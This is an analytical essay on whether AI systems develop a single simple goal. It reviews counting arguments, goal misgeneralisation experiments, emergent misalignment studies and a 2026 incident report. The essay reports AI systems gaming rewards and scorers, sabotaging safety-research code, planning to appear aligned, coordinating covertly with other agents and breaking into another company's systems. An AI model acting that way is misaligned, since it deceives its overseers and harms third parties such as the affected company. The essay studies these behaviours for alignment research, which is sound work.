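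This may be a good argument that the goal won't be helpfulness, but it counts against premise 5. Although the instruction to pick a goal at random is simple, the resulting goal almost certainly isn't, because hardly any random string has a description much shorter than itself. Someone who relies on this argument should expect an AI to have a strange and complicated goal.

The same problem arises if we weight goals by simplicity. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, any particular 10-bit goal is about a thousand times more likely than any particular 20-bit goal, but there can be about a thousand times as many 20-bit goals. The two groups may then be about equally likely overall. To conclude that the goal will be simple, we need a much stronger bias toward simplicity or a reason to think that most possible goals are short.

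Some critics think the counting argument doesn't even show that a system's goal will be the wrong one. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6, because the evidence makes some guesses far more likely than others. A defender of counting replied that unwanted goals still outweigh wanted ones after each is weighted by how well it fits the training data and how readily a network would learn it. That could be true, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the weights, which nobody has calculated for a real system.

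### Whether there is a goal to describe

All these comparisons assume that a system has a definite goal whose length we could measure. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption, which they call *goal realism*. They think a trained system learns many habits that apply in different situations, and people may then find it useful to summarise those habits as a goal. In their view, training rarely produces a separate slot for a goal, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of knowledge that its present task doesn't need.

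Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's habitat, flies and small black dots in the air are usually the same things, so natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at one over frogs that aim at the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about which the frog aims at. If they are right, there is also no precise fact about how simple the frog's goal is, since "small black dot" is presumably a simpler target for a frog's eye than "fly".

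Even a goal written explicitly into a system may not describe what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This goal is short and explicit, but if the software compares an enormous number of plans, they expect it to choose odd ones that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating theatre over and over without operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, because the second network learned from ordinary plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

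The example shows that a short objective combined with a powerful search doesn't always produce a dangerous, coherent plan. It is less convincing for a system that predicts the results of its plans and chooses between them on that basis. Carlsmith notes that people do act on goals they represent. If someone books a flight because they want to go to New York, the goal explains the booking better than a list of habits would. The more an AI works this way, the more sense it makes to ask how simple its goal is.

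Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticisms of the counting argument are good but don't justify so low a figure. Refuting an argument for scheming leaves us uncertain whether scheming will happen, unless we also have strong evidence that it won't.

### Choosing what to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, compares the dispute to a puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, so that its corners touch the edge, and then draw a chord at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

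- If we choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
- If we choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. The essay argues that "a random goal" is just as ambiguous, because the share of goals that are friendly to humans, or simple, depends on how we list the goals, much as Greenland's apparent size depends on the map projection.

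A commenter replied that this hardly matters, because friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any list. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it counts lists and gives each one equal weight. The author also pointed out that most of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce little more than a blob of brain, and hardly any would give it legs. But legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution selects for them. If training selects for simple goals in the same way, most AI systems could have them even if such goals are a tiny share of every list. Without that selection, finding a list on which simple goals are common would be no reason to expect them.

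## What trained systems pursue outside their training

Researchers can test premises 4 and 5 by training a system, changing its surroundings and watching what it does. If both premises are true, the system will keep pursuing the one simple goal it had in training. Alternatively, training may give the system many dispositions, and the situation may determine which it acts on, or its mistakes outside training may have no consistent aim. In most of these experiments, a "goal" is a description that fits the system's behaviour, whether or not the system represents that goal.

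| Prediction | The same new situation, repeated | Several different new situations |
|---|---|---|
| One simple goal | The same mistake each time | All the mistakes serve the same end |
| Many dispositions | Mostly the same mistake | The mistakes serve different ends |
| No consistent aim | Different mistakes each time | The mistakes serve no end |

The warehouse robot would fit the first prediction if it brought red boxes to the north door of any building it worked in. It would fit the second if it sorted boxes by colour at the belt but by address at the loading bay.

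### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They reported this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that defined goal misgeneralisation.

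*CoinRun* repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but mostly by luck. A script that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent probably did slightly better because it dodged monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

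Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often they moved the coin in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Moving it in just 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third, although agents then died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins wherever they were.

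So the agent learned the simpler rule when nothing in training contradicted it, and a small amount of contrary evidence was usually enough to change that. Developers can use this only if they know which coincidence in the training data to break. *CoinRun* tests a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI for identifying such coincidences. The algorithm compared images from the new levels with those from training and produced two guesses about what earned the reward. When a person chose the right guess, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without human input, an agent that pursued the average of the two guesses got it in 65.42%.

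### Whether "go right" is a goal

CoinRun seems to favour the first prediction, since the agent makes the same mistake in level after level and a few words describe its behaviour. But those words may describe a habit rather than a goal. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned "move right" because this is simple in terms of its actions. An agent with that habit, plus reflexes for jumping over things, would behave like one with the goal of reaching the end. A level where the only route to the end started with a long detour to the left would help show whether the agent had the habit or the goal.

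Besides choosing actions, the network estimated how much reward was coming, and this estimate responded much more strongly to the wall at the end of the level than to the coin. This is some evidence that the network associated the end of the level with reward. But the agent doesn't use the estimate to choose its actions, so the wall may have had little to do with why it ran right.

A habit is a less convincing explanation of the other experiments by Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. Every maze was different, so a fixed habit of moving up and right would often have led the agent into a dead end.

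In another maze game, the agent picked up keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. "Collect keys" is a simple description of this behavior, but a reader of the paper suggested that "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" might fit as well.

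Low scores in such tests could also mean that an agent had simply become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked this by also scoring agents on the unintended goal, in levels where the two goals conflicted. The agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the unintended one, so they were still competent.

In these cases, a simple aim did continue outside training, but the researchers designed the games to produce that result. Each agent had one task, and in most of the games an obvious substitute for the goal earned the same reward in training. Koch and colleagues say their experiments show that such failures exist but don't prove that they will occur in problems people care about.

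### Agents with a training history

The results are less simple when the training is more complicated. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to pursue one object and then a second. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, running it 100 times per pair in mazes containing both, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

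Nothing in training required an agent to choose consistently between objects, so the choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and assumed that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If an agent scores a cross at 2, a ring at 1 and a diamond at 0, it should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, the ring over the diamond 73% of the time, and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring and the ring to the diamond, but the diamond to the cross. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for random guessing.

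This counts strongly against the third prediction, at least for these agents. But a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from one simple goal. The agents trained on two objects still valued features of the first after learning to pursue the second. If the objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent came to value that feature more and the second object's new features less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

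The evidence here supports premise 4 fairly well, because early goals persisted, although later training added to them. Brown and Young could predict much of the outcome with a model that tracks a few variables through the agent's training. The goal an agent pursued in a new maze depended on its training history and on which features its network learned most readily.

The features that trained agents followed differed between experiments. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, which matched the original gem's colour. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape. Both experiments used networks that learned from images, so whether "yellow things" or "gems" is the simpler goal depends on the details, even for fairly similar systems.

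### Bad code and bad advice

Language models have a much longer training history than these agents, and they can fail in more ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

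When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the broad misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant.

The training only concerned code, so it is less obvious why the model should learn anything so broad. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this with examples of bad medical advice. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again. The broadly misaligned solution fitted the training examples better for a given amount of change to the network, and it withstood random disturbances better.

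"Give bad advice" may be simpler to represent than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Ngo and colleagues gave a similar reason for InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French. The bad-advice result is probably the best evidence from language models that a bias towards simplicity affects which dispositions carry over. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

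But the resulting model doesn't behave as though it has one simple goal. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the questions that Betley and colleagues selected were still acceptable. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven. They could use the model's internal activity on a question before the extra training to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. So the training seems to have acted on associations that the model already had, which were stronger for some questions than for others.

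Other studies differ on how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that it occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, even when training changes very little of the network. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the training method. It compared two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, one that adjusts the whole network and one that trains a small addition to it, with secure code and good medical advice as controls.

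*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor properties of the training data made a large difference. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could still misalign and realign the models repeatedly. It would be surprising if example length had so much influence on a deeply held goal.

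The measurements are uncertain too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the same set of answers can get substantially different misalignment scores depending on which model judges them and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The scores also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The evidence favours many dispositions over one goal, but some of what researchers have measured may come from the scoring method or a loss of ability.

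### What a model learns from cheating

Betley and colleagues wrote their training examples to contain bad behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. They gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real programming environments, where those methods worked. Such cheating, which earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted, is called *reward hacking*.

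At about the same time the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included a plan to appear aligned.

The sabotage isn't explained very well by supposing that the model had acquired a single goal, to get reward, and treated everything else as a means, because sabotage earned it no reward. The effect of safety training also counts against this explanation. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so its behaviour depended on the kind of situation it was in.

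The other result is that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't become misaligned elsewhere. The rewards and the cheating were the same as without that instruction, so neither alone can determine what carries over. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like an assistant that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission doesn't. This result fits the second prediction better than the first.

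The first prediction could still be right if the misaligned model had one goal and hid it in chats. Its plans to appear aligned give this some support, but a model that consistently hid a goal would presumably also have hidden it while sabotaging the researchers' code.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The third prediction has its best support in a study from early 2026. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

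$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error, summed over all the questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right one.

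Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

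Greater ability didn't reliably make models more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

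Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The finding about long tasks is important, because the argument for a simple goal is mostly about systems that carry out long plans. But variance between attempts isn't the same as aimlessness within an attempt. Suppose a model picks the right answer, A, in 90% of attempts and the same wrong answer, B, in the other 10%. In the squared-error version of the measure, one of three that the study tried, the total error is 0.2 and the squared bias is 0.02, so the error-incoherence is

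$$\frac{0.2 - 0.02}{0.2} = 0.9.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot goes by address on nine days out of ten and by colour on the tenth. Its error-incoherence for a mismatched parcel is also 0.9, although it may pursue red parcels flawlessly on the tenth day. A system that did something harmful and well planned in one run out of ten would look just as incoherent by this measure.

The tasks also limit the conclusion. Each multiple-choice question has a right answer, and each software repair has tests to pass. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, which isn't evidence about its goals. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks didn't involve badly specified objectives. They worry that with such objectives, consistent error would come to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. In CoinRun, the reward was right but the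 training levels left its purpose ambiguous, and the agent made a consistent mistake.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average its actions, since it can't undo them and try again, but it can check its plans before acting. A system with enough computing power might therefore become more consistent without its goals changing.

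### Stated preferences

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented language models with choices between outcomes and tested whether a utility function could account for their answers. It reports that more capable models had more coherent preferences and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The study treats this as evidence that models develop value systems of their own.

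The answers' fit to a utility function is evidence against the third prediction, since random answers wouldn't fit one. As with Brown and Young's mazes, the test could have failed, because a few hundred scores have to account for far more choices. The fit is much weaker evidence for a simple goal, because a list of scores for hundreds of outcomes is a long description unless some short principle generates the scores.

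Critics object that these questions force the model to choose. If it has no settled preference between two outcomes, its answer may depend on the wording or order of the options, and averaging many answers can make it look like the model has one. A model may also have learned from human writing that curing a disease is better than losing a parcel. More capable models would then answer more consistently because they know more about what people say, whether or not those answers influence what the models do. The agents in Brown and Young's study had to go to the object they preferred, which makes their choices better evidence of a goal.

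### Goals that fade over a long task

An agent that works for a long time has many chances to depart from its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing goals, and measured how far they drifted from the original. Sometimes the agent first had to pursue another goal as a means to its own. This is like telling the warehouse robot to spend a week clearing the aisles so it can deliver parcels faster, then seeing whether it goes back to delivering.

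All the agents drifted somewhat, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period or faced pressure to change. Capability made a large difference. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens of the hardest test. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents drift partly because they become more likely to continue the pattern of their recent actions as the record of those actions grows. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal.

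Drift of this kind favours the second prediction, because the recent context competes with the instruction. It doesn't directly test premise 4, because the goal came from the prompt, and an agent could drift away from it while keeping the dispositions it learned in training. But it weakens the claim that an agent must hold on to a goal to be useful.

### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on an evaluation called ExploitGym when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

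About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate communicated through an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and says that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

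Several days of coordinated work are hard to describe as error with no consistent aim. But counting each agent as separate evidence overstates the case, because agents that read one another's messages aren't independent. At least one agent judged another's actions malicious and declined to take part. The record is also imperfect, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

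Three explanations fit the reported motive. The agents might have had a lasting goal of getting high scores, which would be the kind of simple goal that Cohen and colleagues predict. They might have been pursuing only success at this evaluation, by whatever means it took, because someone had given them that task. Or they might have had a habit of investigating whatever grades their work, because training had often rewarded it. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks is compatible with all three.

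We could distinguish these explanations by changing the situation:

| Explanation | The task has no scorer | There is a scorer, but the instructions say the score doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal of high scores | Looks for something to score well on | Studies the scorer |
| Goal bound to the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| Habit from training | Does the task | Studies the scorer |

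The incident involved neither situation, so it can't settle the question. The agents pursued an aim flexibly for days, so they probably weren't acting on a simple reflex, but this doesn't show that the aim would outlast the evaluation. I think a task-bound goal, probably strengthened by habits from training, explains what they did at least as well as a lasting goal of getting high scores.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out, after incidents like this one, whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour. If agents had repeatedly earned rewards for working out how graders operated, the habit would be much easier to explain. A goal limited to the task would not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents did the damage while the task was still running.

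### Amodei's objection

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the usual case for power-seeking AI rests on a hidden assumption that a model will single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated than that. Models learn a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they train on, and later training makes some of these more prominent.

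The experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking fit this description well. They show why the second prediction needn't be reassuring, and Amodei doesn't claim it is. He suggests a model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might also conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players, or develop a paranoid or violent personality. A powerful system could do great harm in any of these ways without a simple goal.

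Defenders of the simple-goal argument reply that more capable models may differ from present ones. Developers will probably train future systems for longer on tasks that need sustained planning, where conflicting dispositions would waste effort. Grace's argument about pressure towards consistency is a reason to expect this training to remove some of those conflicts. A persona learned from human writing might also matter less after extensive reinforcement learning.

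Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models have more coherent stated preferences, and the more capable agents in the drift tests kept to their goals better. Hägele and colleagues found no such trend on their hardest questions. All three studies used models now well behind the best ones, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident were more recent and kept up a joint effort for days.

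The reply is a reasonable warning against relying on today's models, but it applies equally to the experiments that favour the first prediction. If a modern language model is a poor guide to a superintelligence, a small network that runs to the right in a video game is a worse one. Greater consistency also wouldn't necessarily make a goal simple. Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences among objects they had never seen, and those preferences still combined what they had learned at different stages of training.
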